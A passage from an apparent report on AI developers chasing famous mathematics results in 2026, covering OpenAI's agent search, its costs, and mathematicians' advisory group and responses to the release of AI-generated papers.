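Individual curiosity probably mattered too. Alpöge is a number theorist, and he described the Riemann hypothesis as a principal guiding light and said he felt its loss. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), he called the timing of his announcement "horrible" but said he could not have lived with waiting any longer. This suggests personal urgency more than planned publicity. Anthropic still gained from the attention, and a developer that hires ambitious mathematicians and gives them its best models can expect them to try famous problems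 without being told to.

The September search is some of the clearest evidence for the second link, that developers move effort toward visible wins. OpenAI diverted thousands of agents to famous problems within days of hearing a rumour of a rival's success. But even at public prices, the search would have cost $20 million, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's third-quarter spending. This figure leaves out staff time and the cost of the model's training, which had already begun when OpenAI heard the rumour.

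Much less evidence supports the third link, that the model would otherwise have had different abilities. Most of the October results needed only one prompt and one agent, as one might expect if the ability came from a generally stronger model rather than a special system for mathematics. The pace surprised OpenAI's mathematicians, which it might not have done if the company had spent months preparing the model for these problems, but the people who choose training tasks may have expected it. To judge this link, outsiders would need to know how much of the model's reinforcement learning used mathematics.

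### Changes in practice

OpenAI began to consult mathematicians within two weeks of the declaration. It approached several about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study. Its nine members are unpaid and offer advice to any AI company. They include Gowers and Hairer, so the group has both a prominent critic of the declaration and one of its signatories. OpenAI said from the start that the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new results.

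The group published recommendations on 29 September. OpenAI drew on them for its October release by putting the papers in a public repository with rules for revising and citing them, as it explained in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The group had also made a more important request, that developers stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, but OpenAI rejected it and said it needed to continue, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

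OpenAI described its manuscripts for the 26 October results as "raw research data" and recruited outside experts as "shepherds", each of whom would organise a group to understand the work. The experts recommended a different way of releasing the results in each of the three fields. This arrangement responds directly to Cohn's concern, though it leaves most of the explaining to people outside the company. Mathematicians have also begun to organise without the companies. Shortly before the declaration, a group of them launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been planning since before the Navier–Stokes result.
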